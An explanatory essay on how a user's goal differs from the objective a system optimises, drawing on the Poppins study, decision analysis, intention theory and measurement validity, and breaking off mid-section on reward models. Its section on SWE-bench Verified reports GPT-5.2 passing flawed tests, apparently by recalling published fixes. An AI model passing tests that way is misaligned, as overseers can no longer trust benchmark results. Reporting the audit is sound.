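# A user's goal and the objective a system optimises

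## What a goal and an objective are

A goal is what a person is trying to achieve over some period of time. An objective is that goal as a person or system has expressed it for a search to work towards, such as a written instruction or a number to increase. People who pursue their own goals unaided rarely need the distinction. It matters when something else, such as a recommendation algorithm or a language model, does the searching, because the search follows the objective, which may not match what the person wanted.

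*Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mary, an imaginary researcher who is revising the section of a paper that describes her system. She has looked at it for so long that she can't tell whether it makes sense. She clicks a button in Poppins, a browser extension that Lam, Guo and colleagues built, which captures her window and passes it to a language model. The model infers two candidate objectives: "Enhance technical clarity", with a weight of 9, and "Strengthen evaluation presentation", with a weight of 8. Poppins uses the higher-weighted one to steer what it generates next, beginning with a set of simulated advisers (among them a "Technical Writing Specialist") who comment on the draft.

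Lam and colleagues define a goal as "a user's intention or aim for a window of time". The window may last a minute for a chore like deleting an old system name from a draft, or many weeks for an ambition like writing more clearly. They define an objective as a system's operationalisation of the goal into a form that can guide optimisation. Operationalising a goal means choosing which observable things count as more or less of what the person wants.

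In Poppins, an objective is a record with three fields: a name (a short phrase), a description (one or two sentences), and a weight (a number from 1 to 10 that estimates how important the objective is to the user). The weight only ranks the candidate objectives against each other. It does not measure how clear Mary's section is or how likely the inference is to be right. In her case, a one-point difference in weight determines whether Poppins helps her with clarity or with the evaluation, though she can open the list and pick the other objective.

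### Four parts that can fail separately

Mary has the goal. The model that reads her captured window operationalises it by writing a record, which is the objective. The optimiser is the process that searches for options that score higher on that objective. In Poppins, one language model proposes advisers or tools and another scores them. One agent can hold two of these roles. By default, Claude Sonnet 3.7 both wrote the objectives and proposed the candidates, and a user who types in her own objective both has the goal and operationalises it.

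Any of the four can fail Mary while the other three work. Mary herself may ask for clarity and get it, when on reflection she would have cared more about how she presents her evaluation but did not think of it that afternoon. There is good evidence that people overlook their own wants in this way. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school, as all of them had already done in reality, and to list everything that mattered to them in the choice. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 and matched them to their own lists. In the 62 usable responses, the average student ticked 13.6 items, having listed 6.0 of them and missed 7.6. A checklist probably prompts people to tick things they care little about, so the raw count may overstate the gap. The rankings are harder to explain this way, since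 71% had failed to list at least one of the five items they later ranked highest, and 10% had missed the item they ranked first.

A system can turn a goal into the wrong objective even when the person is clear about what they want. Lam and colleagues give two versions of Mary's story. In one, she wants the section to be more compelling, and the system infers "Strengthen the narrative argument". In the other, she worries whether it makes sense, and the system infers the objective about clarity. Her screen could look much the same in both, so a model that sees only a single capture could infer the wrong objective. Lam and colleagues list this narrow view of the user among the limitations of their method. The later steps would then work as intended but pursue the wrong objective.

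An objective can also become outdated, which means it still encodes something the user has since changed or dropped. Later in the story, Mary moves to Figma, a drawing program, to mock up a diagram of her system. She runs Poppins again and it infers a new objective, "Create clear visual representations of the AI system". If Poppins had kept the old objective, it would have continued to offer her advice about prose, even though that objective was right when the model wrote it.

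Even with the right record, the optimiser can still fail, because the generating model may produce no good proposals or the scoring model may score the wrong one highest. Some of the tools that Poppins built had buttons that did nothing. In the version where Mary wants a stronger narrative, the scoring step has to filter out feedback that mentions the importance of narrative but gives no advice on how to supply one.

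Keeping the four apart is useful because they need different repairs. Asking Mary more questions will not fix a dead button, and a larger search will not correct a misread goal and may well make matters worse. Optimisation pressure is the strength with which a search selects for a high score. Lam and colleagues varied it directly in their experiments by having the scoring model choose the best of 1, 10 or 100 candidates. There is no selection with one candidate, but the best of 100 fits the objective more closely, including whatever the objective gets wrong or leaves out. This effect is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

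### An objective need not be a measure

The phrase "Enhance technical clarity" can guide a search even though it contains no quantity. Poppins uses it in two ways. First, it puts the record before the instructions to the generating model, so that the words shape the proposals without any scoring. Then, for each proposed adviser or tool, it sends the objective's name and description to a second model, GPT-4o mini, along with a description of the proposal. The second model rates from 0 to 1 how relevant and helpful the proposal is for accomplishing the goal. This prompt omits the objective's weight, which Poppins does not use after it has chosen which objective to pursue.

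The score therefore depends on both the record and the judge, and a different judge could give the same two sentences a different score. The score also doesn't directly measure what Mary wants, because it rates the description of a tool that she has not yet used and that has not made her section any clearer.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but find harder to measure. The judge's score is a proxy for usefulness to Mary. The record alone is not a proxy, because it yields no quantity until a model compares candidates with it. A proxy becomes an objective when a search optimises for it, but an objective can also be a sentence, so "objective" is a broader term than "measurable proxy". A sentence can fail as an objective because it leaves gaps that the judge fills with its own interpretation, while a number needs no interpretation from the judge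 but may track the wrong thing.

Any objective has to separate one candidate from another. In the telling about narrative, Mary at first leaves the inferred objective out of the scoring. She writes her own rubric instead and has a model rate feedback for overall quality and intellectual rigour. The rubric describes good feedback reasonably well, but many of the options get similarly high scores, so the search has very little basis for choosing between them.

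### The same words in other fields

From here on, "goal" means the person's aim and "objective" means what guides the search, as in Lam and colleagues' definitions. This distinction is hard to maintain. Their own prompts call the inferred records "goals", and when Mary asks a simulated "AI Systems Architect" to comment on her diagram, it reports confusion between "goals" and "objectives". Other fields define the terms differently, and one nearly reverses their meanings.

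In decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically, an objective is something a person cares about. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a founding text of the field, deals with people whose objectives conflict and who must work out how much of one they would give up for another. Bond and colleagues define an objective as a desire that the decision maker wants to achieve through the decision. They give the example of someone who hopes to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep costs down on a summer holiday. They note that other writers call objectives "criteria" or "goals".

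Decision analysts call the measure an attribute. Keeney and Gregory (2005) explain in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* that an attribute clarifies what an objective means and measures how far each alternative would achieve it. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) describe a proxy attribute in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* as an indirect measure of the ultimate objective. A decision analyst would therefore call Mary's wish for a clear section her objective, and the share of test readers who could follow the section an attribute.

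Decision analysts also distinguish fundamental objectives, which are ends in themselves, from means objectives, which serve a further end. In an example from Bond and colleagues, one student wants more knowledge only because it will bring a higher salary, while another may want the knowledge for its own sake. Management writers tend to use "objective" only for the means. University of Wisconsin Extension's *About Objectives* (2022), a guide for planning and evaluating public programmes, describes goals as broad end states and objectives as the more specific means to them. It quotes the evaluator Patton's view that specificity is the only thing that consistently separates the two. Howell, who writes on objectives, targets and action plans, also separates them by time, with goals 5 to 20 years out and objectives usually taking one or two years, both much longer than Mary's afternoon of work.

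Even within management, the meaning of "objective" varies. TTUHSC El Paso, a health sciences university in Texas, tells staff in a planning guide to use objectives to "operationalize and measure" progress towards goals, which is very close to Lam and colleagues' usage. The California Department of Technology, however, teaches a popular scheme called "objectives and key results", in which the objective is a one-sentence qualitative goal for a set period and the key results are the numbers that show whether a team has met it.

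Machine learning defines the term most exactly. An objective function is the function an algorithm tries to maximise or minimise. Raschka, in *What is the difference between a cost function and a loss function*, treats it as the general term that covers, among other things, the error a model minimises and the total reward it maximises. This meaning is close to Lam and colleagues' sense of "objective" but narrower, because an objective function must return a number and Mary's record doesn't return one by itself.

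The field also has a standard illustration of how an objective and an aim come apart. Someone who trains a model to make predictions wants it to do well on cases it has not met. The training algorithm can only minimise the average error on the examples it has:

training objective = (1/*n*) × (sum of the errors on the *n* training examples)

*Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, plots this average (the "empirical risk") and the error expected across all cases (the "risk"). It marks the minimum of the empirical risk at 1.0 on the horizontal axis and the minimum of the risk at 1.1, so an algorithm that minimised its objective perfectly would stop slightly short of what its user wanted.

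The two ideas are closest together in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number, the reward, that it receives for what it does. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the user as defining the reward function to encourage some desired behaviour, which treats the desire and the reward as separate things. But Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" (2004) holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward. Read strictly, this makes a goal the same thing as an objective of that form. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) remarks that the word "goal" leads a "conflicted life" in the field as a result, and objects that tying it to total reward is limiting.

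Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) spells out what those requirements exclude. A reward puts every outcome on a single scale, so it cannot express a goal under which two outcomes cannot be compared, or under which two goods have no common measure. Mary may have such a goal. If she cannot say how much clarity she would trade for a better-presented evaluation, no single number represents what she wants, and whoever writes the reward has to choose the trade-off for her. Poppins avoids the trade-off by pursuing the objective with weight 9 and dropping the one with weight 8.

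## The user's goal and the time for which it is held

Lam and colleagues tie a goal to a period of time but don't say what starts or ends that period. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque answered this exactly for what they called a persistent goal. They were writing about artificial agents as well as people, and wanted to specify when an agent can drop a goal.

### What it takes to hold a goal

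Someone has a persistent goal *p* if she believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting this until she believes either that it has come about or that it never will. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call a person like this "fanatically" committed. Their own definition, which differs slightly from the earlier one, leaves room for a reason *q*, so that the goal can also lapse when she comes to believe that the reason no longer holds:

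PGOAL(*x*, *p*, *q*) = BEL(*x*, not *p*) and GOAL(*x*, eventually *p*) and UNTIL([BEL(*x*, *p*) or BEL(*x*, never *p*) or BEL(*x*, not *q*)], GOAL(*x*, eventually *p*))

BEL means that *x* believes something, GOAL that *x* wants it, and UNTIL(A, B) that B stays true at least until A becomes true.

Let *p* be "the section is clear" and *q* be "we are submitting this paper". Mary's window opens when she believes the section is unclear and wants to make it clear. It closes when she rereads the section and finds it clear, decides that no description this short could be clear, or hears that her co-authors have withdrawn the paper. Each of these is a change in what she believes. The window closes even if she is wrong to think the section is clear, so the end of a goal is poor evidence that the person got what she wanted.

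As the story is told, though, Mary doesn't quite meet the definition, which requires her to believe that her section is unclear. She can't tell whether it makes sense, so she lacks that belief. One repair is to redescribe her goal as knowing that a reader can follow the section, since she does believe that she doesn't know this yet. The two descriptions call for different help. A favourable report from a test reader would achieve the redescribed goal without any change to the section, while a rewrite alone would not.

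The definition only rules out dropping the goal too early. Other assumptions in the theory require an agent's goals to be consistent with its beliefs, so she must drop the goal when she thinks it is impossible. But she can keep the goal after her reason for it no longer applies, because nothing in the theory requires her to drop it then.

The definition also doesn't require her to do anything. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) respond to Singh, who showed that under certain assumptions the 1990 theory implies that even an improbable goal will come true without any action by the agent. They repair the theory by assuming that agents don't put off acting for ever. The everyday notion of a goal needs a similar condition. A person who would like to write more clearly but will never do anything about it isn't trying to, so she doesn't have it as a goal.

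Mary stops holding the goal when her beliefs change, and other people may not notice. Levesque and colleagues give an example of two drivers, in which A leads B home until B knows the way. If each has only his own goal, B may recognise the route and pull over to look at the scenery, and A cannot tell whether B has learned the way or broken down. In their account, when two people are jointly committed to a goal, whichever of them finds out that it has been achieved or is impossible acquires a new goal of making this known to the other. Mary and Poppins have no such arrangement, so Poppins has no information that she has moved on to her diagram until she runs it again.

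*Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes agents that drop a goal they think is impossible but may take it up again if they later decide they were mistaken.

### Why people do not keep reopening the question

The philosopher Michael Bratman explained in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) why it is usually sensible for a person like Mary not to reconsider all her options every minute, even if she could in principle. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise his view that an intention is a partial plan that a person is committed to carrying out, and that it does not reduce to her beliefs and desires. Once Mary has an intention, she has to work out how to carry it out, rules out other intentions that conflict with it, and is disposed to try again if an attempt fails. *Intention Is Choice With Commitment* gives an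 example of such a conflict, in which a cook has one egg and intends to boil it, so can't sensibly intend to make an omelette as well.

Intentions could not support planning if people reconsidered them whenever something new came up. People have limited time and attention for deliberation. A person's later plans also assume that she will do what she has decided to do, and other people's plans may too. Bratman defends sticking to plans as a reasonable general habit, but sticking to a particular plan can still be a mistake.

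Experiments suggest that people do hold on to goals in this way, sometimes for too long. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews a study in which people chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned the costs before choosing and others afterwards. Adults and children who learned the costs afterwards tended to keep their choice, although they had not yet put any effort or money into it. In another experiment, people moved step by step towards a chosen goal while receiving updates about its value and that of the alternatives. They increasingly ignored news about the alternatives, even when they should have switched, but still responded when their own goal lost value.

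So people are less stubborn than the "fanatical" agent, who would pursue a goal however little it had come to be worth, but they don't reliably give up a goal when their reason for it lapses. Holton and colleagues adapt the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's example of playing a sport, using football. People start a game to see their friends or get some exercise. Once it starts, they want to win, and they may keep trying after the game has stopped being fun or healthy. A system that helped them win would be serving a goal they really have, but not the reasons they took it up.

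### Desires, preferences, instructions and tasks

Several other things can pass for a goal, and a system that mistakes one of them for the goal will pursue the wrong thing.

A person can desire something impossible. Mary may wish she had started the section a month earlier, but she can't try to bring that about. Desires can also contradict one another, but Rao and Georgeff require an agent's goals to be consistent desires that she has chosen and believes she can achieve.

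A preference ranks options and can change while the goal stays the same. People often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one when both are distant, then briefly prefer the smaller one when it is within reach. Holton and colleagues describe someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne and passes a take-out restaurant in the evening. As he passes, he may briefly prefer the take-out, though he still means to cook. What he buys or clicks on at that moment is evidence of his preference, and only indirectly of his goal.

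An instruction can fit several goals equally well. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who asks an AI system to summarise a report. She might be preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or getting to know a new project, and each would call for a different summary. The system can't work out which one to write from the instruction alone.

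A task is a piece of work done for the sake of a goal. If the usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets, the cook may drive to another, which changes the task but keeps the goal. Holton and colleagues note that people are often strikingly flexible about the means but rigid about the end. A goal can also be achieved without doing the task, as when Mary plans to rewrite a confusing paragraph and her co-author deletes it.

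### Goals inside goals

Mary may want to fix a sentence, finish the paper and learn to write more clearly, all at once. The sentence takes a minute, the paper takes weeks, and learning to write more clearly may take years. A persistent goal allows this nesting because the reason *q* for one goal can be another goal, and Levesque and colleagues build chains of goals this way. Mary wants to fix the sentence because she wants to finish the paper. If she abandons the paper, she can leave the sentence alone, but she still has to finish the paper after she fixes the sentence.

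But chains are too simple for most people's goals. Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft, who want AI systems to keep a lasting record of what users are trying to achieve, propose a graph in which "why" links lead from a goal to the broader goals it serves and "how" links lead to the steps toward it. One step can serve several goals, one goal can have several routes, and an action that advances one goal can set back another. If Mary has a language model rewrite her sentence, she finishes the paper sooner but gets no practice at writing. Whether the rewrite helped her depends on the period over which one judges it.

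Goals with the longest windows fit Cohen and Levesque's definition least well. Mary will probably never come to believe that she writes clearly and can stop trying. Designers of software agents have a separate category for such goals, the maintenance goal, which is a condition to keep true and to restore whenever it fails. It has no natural finish, and usually ends because the person gives it up or something else takes its place.

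Marc Hassenzahl, who studies how people experience products, distinguishes do-goals from be-goals. *What is Usability?* (Speicher, 2015) describes do-goals as things to accomplish, such as completing an online checkout, and be-goals as concerning the self, such as feeling satisfied. A person can achieve either without the other. In Speicher's example of a do-goal, participants testing a search page had to find a birthday present for a good friend for no more than €50. A participant could find an acceptable present in two minutes and still feel that she had been a careless friend. Both kinds of goal can be brief or long, since a person can want to have fun for ten minutes and spend years completing a degree. The distinction matters because an instruction usually states only the do-goal.

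### Conflicting and unformed goals

The formal theories describe an idealised person. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents know their own goals perfectly and that those goals are consistent with each other. Molinaro and colleagues instead assume that goals are partly latent (unexpressed, unspecified or unknown even to the person who has them), change as people learn and act, and form hierarchies. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment of its own, but the psychology it draws on fits ordinary experience better than the assumption of perfect self-knowledge does.

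Suppose Mary wants to submit by Friday and also to add an experiment that she knows will take two weeks. She works on the text in the mornings and on the experiment in the afternoons. In Rao and Georgeff's theory, these are two desires until she chooses between them. Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a better theory would give an agent changing priorities and let it drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one. Neither option describes her week very well, because she is working towards both. It seems better to say that she has two goals and that at least one of them will fail. On Bratman's account, she can have both intentions, but she has made a mistake because one should have ruled out the other.

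Many conflicts are milder than this. The formal definition requires only that each goal come true eventually, so a short paper now and a full version next year are consistent. Clarity and brevity compete by degree, which the definition can't express because it is built on statements that are either true or false. In all of these cases, a system can't work out from the goals alone how to choose between them. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that a record of goals might mark the discordant ones as awaiting resolution, which at least leaves the decision with the user.

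A person who cannot say what would count as success is harder to fit into this account, because a persistent goal needs some *p* that she believes to be false. Sometimes she has one but can't put it into words. Mary may be unable to describe a good opening paragraph and still know one when she reads it. At other times she hasn't decided. If she doesn't know what her section should argue, she isn't yet trying to make a particular argument, but she does have the goal of settling on one, and she will know when she has done so. A system that picked an argument and polished it would be acting as though she had already decided. Molinaro and colleagues similarly think that goals in research may need to stay deliberately provisional.

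### Whether there was a goal before anyone asked

Mary's ability to recognise a good opening is evidence of an earlier goal only if the examples she was shown didn't create that goal. Psychology experiments give good reason to worry that they might have. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Choosing draws attention to the chances, while pricing draws it to the money. Slovic and Lichtenstein later argued that people often have no ready-made preference to report and construct one when asked, so the way of asking shapes the answer.

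The objection, applied to goals, is that Mary may have felt only a vague unease about her draft. Poppins offers her "Enhance technical clarity", she agrees, and from then on she wants clarity. If the question created her answer, she had no prior goal for the objective to match, and it makes no sense to complain that a system got her goal wrong.

In the gambling experiments, people want both a better chance of winning and a larger prize however the experimenter asks, but how much of one they would give up for the other depends on how they are asked. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that Mary has a fixed rate of exchange between clarity and a better-presented evaluation, but weaker against the idea that she cares about both.

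There is also evidence that people care about things before anyone reminds them. In the first study by Bond and colleagues, MBA students overlooked about half of their objectives. They ranked the items straight after comparing their own lists with the master list, which could have influenced their answers. In the second study, executive MBA students listed their objectives, ticked the relevant ones on a master list of 31, and circled their top ten. About a week later, they received those ten by email and ranked them. The 70 usable responses contained an average of 14.3 relevant objectives, of which the students had thought of 6.6 unaided and recognised 7.7 only on the list. Among those who returned rankings, 35% had originally missed the objective they now ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. Within the top ten, the average rank was 5.1 for objectives they had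 thought of themselves and 5.8 for the others.

The third study looked at a choice the participants had not yet made. Bond and colleagues recruited 33 first-year MBA students who were looking for a summer internship. They asked the students to think about their objectives several times over a week, consulting other people if they liked, and sent a reminder halfway through. The 28 who finished then ticked an average of 14.8 objectives on a list of 29, including 7.9 they had not thought of themselves. About five days later, the students rated each ticked objective on a scale from 1 to 9. The objectives they had thought of themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised on the list averaged 6.8.

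Bond and colleagues added two items to the ratings. One, "allows me to mentor other employees", wasn't on the master list, and no student had mentioned it. It averaged 2.9. The other, about improving communication skills, was on the list, but only five students had ticked it, and it averaged 4.7. If seeing an objective made people think it important, both should have scored higher. This is a partial test, because there were only two items and the researchers included the mentoring one to check that students were paying attention. But it suggests that the students were judging the suggestions against something they already cared about.

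Later experiments bear more directly on whether the list planted the answers. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tried several ways of getting people to list more objectives. Telling people to do better and warning them that important objectives were missing increased the number they listed without lowering the quality. The warning didn't name any of the missing objectives, so people had to supply them themselves. Bond and colleagues attribute the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of things that matter, and not thinking deeply enough within the range they do consider. On both explanations, people already had objectives that they had failed to list. The challenge may instead have made them invent objectives on the spot, but that is harder to believe of things like pay or location in a choice they have been thinking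 about for months.

These results support a limited reply to Slovic and Lichtenstein. People can have aims they fail to mention, and can recognise them later with some consistency, so a system can miss a goal that its user never stated. But the participants gave all their ratings and rankings within about two weeks, and they were considering large decisions about careers and education, with options they knew a good deal about. The results are weak evidence of what someone wants from an unfamiliar tool on a particular afternoon, when people are most likely to construct an answer. They also don't show that people had settled the trade-offs between their objectives before they were asked.

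Later endorsement is even weaker evidence when the same system both suggests the goal and asks for approval. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which AI systems shaped people's requirements in ways they did not always recognise. They also cite an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals that were equally relevant and better formulated. Someone can therefore agree that a suggested goal suits her without making it her own. If Mary accepts "Enhance technical clarity" and then does nothing about it, her click was poor evidence of a goal. If she works towards it and still stands by it the next day, she has a goal by any of the definitions above. A system can be faithful to that goal from then on, even if she did not have it before Poppins suggested it.

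## How a goal is made measurable

Suppose Mary now wants to make the introduction of her paper clearer. A search can't rank drafts by clarity until someone decides which aspects of clarity count, what to observe for each, when to observe it, how to weigh the aspects against each other, and which faults rule out a draft regardless of its strengths. Anyone who picks a ready-made measure makes all these choices at once, often without noticing.

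Say that her system is a program called Hush, which deals with hospital alarms, and that she has two drafts of the opening. Draft A reads:

> Hospital alarms are a serious problem, and nurses hear hundreds each day. Hush is a new system that helps by learning from each ward and adapting over time.

Draft B reads:

Hospital monitors sound so many false alarms that nurses start to ignore them. Hush learns which alarms the nurses on a ward dismiss and plays those more quietly, leaving the others as loud as before.

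### From a wish to a number

"Clearer" could mean that each sentence is easy to read, that a newcomer can explain afterwards what Hush does, or that the text follows good practice for introductions. Mary may think of only one of these. Bond and colleagues found that people listed more objectives when warned that some were missing, and also when given categories to think about. For Mary, the categories might be the readers, the content and the wording.

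Each aspect then needs something observable to stand for it. For ease of reading, she could use the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a formula that estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Draft A has 27 words, 4 sentences and 38 syllables, which gives a grade of 3.6. Draft B has 40 words, 2 sentences and 57 syllables, which gives 9.0. The words are about equally long in both, so nearly all of the difference in grade comes from sentence length.

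To test whether a newcomer can explain Hush, she could give each draft to 20 people and ask them four questions: what is wrong with the alarms, what Hush learns from, what it does to some alarms, and what it does to the rest. Readers of Draft A might get 24 of their 80 answers right, and readers of Draft B 68.

For good practice, she could write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. Hers has three criteria: the text opens with the problem (weight 4), every sentence has fewer than 20 words (weight 3), and the text explains how the system works (weight 3). A draft's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Both drafts open with the problem. Only Draft A keeps every sentence under 20 words and only Draft B explains how the system works, so each scores 7 out of 10.

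| Measure | Draft A | Draft B | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade (lower is easier) | 3.6 | 9.0 | A |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 30% | 85% | B |
| Rubric score | 0.7 | 0.7 | Tie |

These calculations are all correct. The measures give conflicting results because they reflect different aspects of clarity, and Mary has to decide which aspect she meant.

The period a measure covers matters too. Readers may pass the test with the page in front of them and remember nothing a week later, which is fine if Mary only wants reviewers to follow the rest of the paper. A badly chosen period can also make a measure misleading even when the data are accurate. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how Universal Credit, a British benefits system, measured claimants' monthly income over a rolling month that began when they applied. If someone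 was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall within the same period, so the system would treat their monthly wage as £2,000 and deny them money they needed.

The weights determine the result whenever the aspects conflict. If Mary raises the weight for explaining the system from 3 to 5, Draft A scores 0.58 and Draft B scores 0.75, so the tie came from her weights as much as from the drafts. Whether comprehension matters more than brevity depends on how much of each is at stake. Draft B is 13 words longer and scores 55 percentage points higher on the test, so she should prefer it unless saving one word is worth more than about four points of comprehension to her. People find this kind of judgement hard when one of the quantities is a proxy. Nearly all the people Fischer and colleagues studied gave the proxy too much weight.

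Some requirements should be constraints rather than weighted criteria. Suppose Mary adds "makes no false claims" to the revised rubric with a weight of 2. A third draft that meets every other criterion but falsely says that Hush removes all false alarms would score 12 out of 14, and the truthful Draft B would score 11. If she makes accuracy a constraint instead, the false draft is rejected however well it does on everything else.

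Rubrics for training language models don't always keep weights and constraints separate. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tells the model that writes its rubrics that a response is invalid if it leaves out an "Essential" item. But it also has the model give every item a weight, and in a weighted average a missing essential item lowers the score only by that item's share. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models to follow instructions, makes every criterion a constraint by giving a reward only when a response meets them all. The drawback is that a draft with one small fault scores the same as one that meets no criteria, so the search can't rank failed drafts by how close they are to what the user wants.

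### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

Decision analysts call measures like Mary's attributes, and Keeney and Gregory divide them into natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A natural attribute is a scale that people already use and that measures the thing itself, such as cost in pounds. A constructed attribute is a scale built for the decision at hand, usually because no natural one exists. A proxy attribute measures the thing only indirectly.

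Her rubric is a constructed attribute and the Flesch-Kincaid grade is a proxy. If she wants readers to understand Hush, the share of questions they answer correctly is close to a natural attribute, though she constructed part of it by choosing the questions.

Keeney and Gregory list five properties of a good attribute. It should be unambiguous, so that a given score has a clear meaning; comprehensive, so that it covers the full range of possible results; direct, so that it describes the result people care about; operational, so that people can get the data and make trade-offs with it; and understandable to the people who use it. The grade formula is unambiguous and operational, since anyone can compute it easily, but it is not direct. The comprehension test is direct but less operational. Mary cannot use it if she has to submit on Friday and needs two weeks to find readers.

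*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which examines readability measures, notes that human evaluation is still the gold standard for plain-language summaries, but that many researchers rely on automatic scores because human evaluation is expensive and slow. In *Not too long do read* (2025), seven readability formulas all rated language models' summaries of papers as harder to read than human researchers' summaries, and even harder than the original abstracts. These ratings don't show whether readers understood the models' summaries any less well.

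### Checking the measure before using it

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for qualities, such as personality traits, that no single observation can establish. They proposed checking whether the scores behave as the theory of the trait predicts. Jacobs and Wallach apply this approach to computer systems and stress that validity is a matter of degree.

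A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. One New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a reliable measure can still be wrong. Draft B will get a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.0 every time, even if that grade doesn't reflect how hard the draft is to read.

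Jacobs and Wallach then list seven aspects of validity, which give Mary a series of checks:

- **Face validity:** do the scores look plausible? It is odd for a formula to rate Draft A so highly when it barely describes the system.
- **Content validity:** does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? If Mary shuffles the words within each sentence of Draft B, its grade is still 9.0, though no one could read it.
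- **Convergent validity:** does it agree with other measures that people have good reason to trust?
- **Discriminant validity:** is it picking up something else? Nurses might do well on the comprehension test with either draft because they already know about alarms.
- **Predictive validity:** does it predict related things that are not part of the measure, such as whether reviewers ask what Hush does?
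- **Hypothesis validity:** does it support what people have reason to believe about the concept, for example that explaining terms helps newcomers more than experts?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people use it? Authors who have to reach a low grade may cut their explanations.

Agreement between measures can be misleading when they share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Two of them may agree closely because both treat arrests as a record of crimes, and so miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two language models that judge drafts could also agree because they share a fault.

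It also matters what kind of error a measure makes, a question that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises about language models as judges. Each measurement can be written as:

measurement = true value + systematic error + random error

Averaging many measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. If a judge scores short sentences too high, running it a hundred times won't fix this.

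A measure can fail before anyone optimises for it. Some American health systems used predicted costs of care to choose patients for extra help, assuming that the patients who would cost the most needed the most help. Jacobs and Wallach, citing work by Obermeyer and colleagues, report that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. The patients had done nothing to influence the score, and predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the problem.

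Software tests are a recent and unusually well-documented case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds only if its fix passes all of them. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, it tried to remove bad tests by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

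OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Most of these flaws were tests that reject correct solutions, but some were faults in the problem descriptions. The rate for all 500 is probably lower, since the audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with. Even if every other problem were sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones would make up about 16% of the set.

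In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed at once. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two other bugs. Mary's comprehension test could go wrong in the same ways, by rejecting "makes quieter" because only "attenuates" counted as correct, or by including a question about something the introduction was never supposed to cover.

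The tests also passed models for the wrong reason. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software release that had introduced it. A model could therefore pass by remembering the published fix, even though a correct fix that used another name could fail. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its later audit found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

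### Functions, reward models and rubrics

Designers usually give an optimiser one of three kinds of objective. The oldest is a function that someone writes by hand, like the Flesch-Kincaid formula. Anyone can see what goes into it, and it is quick to compute, which matters when the search is large. Oulasvirta, in *Optimizing User Interfaces for Human Performance* (2017), points out that a designer choosing which of 50 functions to include in an interface has more than 10¹⁵ possible designs, far too many for people to test. But he calls it "tempting but naive" to build the objective from easily computed rules of thumb. He thinks it should predict how well the design will work for its users. To meet this standard, Mary would need a formula that predicted how many questions readers would get right, and data from readers to build it.

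A reward model is a function that a computer learns from human comparisons. People see two drafts and say which is better, and training adjusts the model so that the scores it gives fit their choices. The usual assumption is:

probability that people prefer B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

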